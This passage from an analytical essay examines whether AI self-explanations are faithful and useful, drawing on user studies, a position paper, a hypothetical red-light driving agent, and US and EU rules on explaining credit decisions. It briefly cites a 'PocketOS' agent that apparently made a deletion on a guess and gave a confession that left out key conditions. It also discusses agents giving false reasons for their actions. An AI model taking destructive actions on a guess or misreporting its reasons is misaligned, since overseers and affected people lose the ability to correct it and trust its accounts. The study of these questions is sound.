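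This result is less damning than it looks. In one problem, James runs sprints of 60 metres, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably point to the earlier sentence that gives the length, but deleting it makes no difference because the question also gives the length. The test's correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model starts planning its next step instead of repeating the length. Readers who chose the other sentence were wrong about which sentence affected what the model wrote next, but not necessarily about what the solution depended on. Deleting a sentence can miss a cause that has a backup, just as removing a pedestrian can when the car would also have stopped for a red light.

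### When an explanation helps people judge an answer

In another experiment on how people use explanations, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*) asked high-school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 graduates saw something different alongside the answers.

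The paper reports the share of right answers that people accepted, R, and the share of all their judgements that were correct, A. Since half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers they accepted is

W = 1 + R − 2A.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% |
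| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but these figures support that only weakly. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 5-point rise for one-sided arguments could be due to chance. Two-sided arguments look the most helpful, but that difference is also small.

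A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided arguments, so they weren't DeepSeek-R1's account of how it reached its answers. They may still have helped, because a sound argument about physics can help someone check an answer even if the model didn't use that argument to reach it.

None of these experiments compared a true cause with a false one that fitted the scene equally well. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predict a model's outputs before and after seeing its explanations. A similar design could make this comparison if some participants received false explanations that fitted equally well. With the red-light agent, one group would read "because the light is red" and another "because the car in front braked". Both groups would then predict what the agent does at a red light on an empty road.

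### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that researchers should judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. They doubt that existing tests of faithfulness suit language models, because a model may give different answers to the same question or change its answer when someone removes a comma. It may also answer from memory after researchers delete the words its explanation cites. They suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor.

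This works well for advice. The doctor can check the evidence against the patient, and it hardly matters to her whether that evidence produced the model's suggestion. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also want people to use self-explanations to audit, debug and contest the decisions of autonomous systems, which requires knowing what caused the decision. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that usefulness complements faithfulness but does not replace it.

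Measuring usefulness alone can miss a false explanation, because a false reason can be useful until conditions change. Someone who believes that the red-light agent stops for red lights will predict its action correctly in 920 of the 1,000 recorded scenes, but wrongly at every red light on an empty road. In a trial in ordinary traffic, the explanation would have scored as highly useful.

To predict what an agent will do in new conditions, a person needs to know which feature of the situation changes its decision and have some idea of when it does, as in "I stop when the car ahead brakes, whatever the lights show." Knowing the agent's true purpose can help even more, because goals tend to stay the same when circumstances change. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of someone who intends to drive home and takes another route when the usual one is closed. By the same reasoning, a false statement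 of the agent's purpose will mislead people in more situations than a false statement of what triggered its action.

Putting a passenger at ease requires much less. If the car brakes for a red light but says it braked for a pedestrian she can see, she will probably be satisfied, even though the explanation is false. A true explanation only has to name the object and the action early enough for her to look. Even that may not reassure her, since most of Kaufman and colleagues' participants preferred to take control after accurate explanations. A true reason such as "I braked because my camera lens is dirty" will alarm her, but she should hear it if she may have to take over. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of how different inputs would have changed an AI system's output, and found that only those giving a range of values increased people's reliance on the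 system. That effect disappeared when the researchers hid key information about the case.

A false explanation can waste weeks of an engineer's time when she is repairing an agent. If the agent drives through a red light and she wrongly believes that it responds to lights, she may improve its detection of red lights, which will change nothing. She needs to know a cause that she can alter, which is often an earlier one than a passenger wants to know. In the case of the car with the dirty lens, "The detector registered a pedestrian" would be true, but she also needs to know about the dirt. Some repairs work whatever the agent's reason was. Limiting the PocketOS token, for example, would have blocked the deletion whether or not the agent had guessed.

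Explanations are harder to use for assigning blame, because even a true reason can mislead. Much of what the PocketOS agent confessed to was true, but it left out what people had done to make the deletion possible. An inquiry needs to establish all the conditions that made a difference, who controlled each of them, and what those people could have known. Statements of purpose are especially risky. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could draw attention away from a car's designers by describing a crash as though the car were a person who wanted something. They add that designers could also mislead people this way unintentionally.

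### Contesting a decision

Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant that it refused her because of her low income, when its model had actually marked her down for having lived only briefly at her address. She sends proof of a higher salary, and the bank refuses her again. If the address record was wrong, she never learns that she should correct it. A false reason doesn't help her, even if it sounds sensible, because she needs to know which facts counted against her and what values the bank used for them.

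US credit law comes close to requiring this. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under the official commentary, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant can't see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness, so it can't replace an odd reason with a more convincing one. The changes to Regulation B that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned other matters, such as lending practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group.

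However, the rule doesn't require a full causal explanation. The lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Under the commentary, the lender can choose the reasons in several ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 100 points, which is also the pass mark. An applicant who matches them on everything except residence, where she is 20 points below, and income, where she is 10 below, scores 70. The lender could truthfully list both factors without having to tell her that she would need to improve both to pass. Bringing residence up to the average would take her only to 90, and doing the same for income would take her only to 80.

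Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers more kinds of decisions but describes the explanation less precisely. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, including road traffic management, and it doesn't entitle a passenger to an explanation of why her car braked.

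Unlike the US commentary, Article 86 doesn't expressly require the explanation to match the factors actually used, though a false explanation could hardly be meaningful. Article 86 also leaves unclear how much of the system's workings the explanation must cover. An employer could explain that it interviewed only the ten applicants a program ranked highest, without knowing what in the CVs had produced the ranking.

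It is also uncertain when people can start to rely on Article 86. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For the uses that Article 86 covers, those duties now start in December 2027. The article is in a different chapter from the duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so people may not be able to rely on it before then.

EU data-protection law already gives some people a more exact right. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. That would answer the kind of question Woodward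 expects a causal explanation to answer, and the company could check its answer by rerunning the credit check with the data changed.
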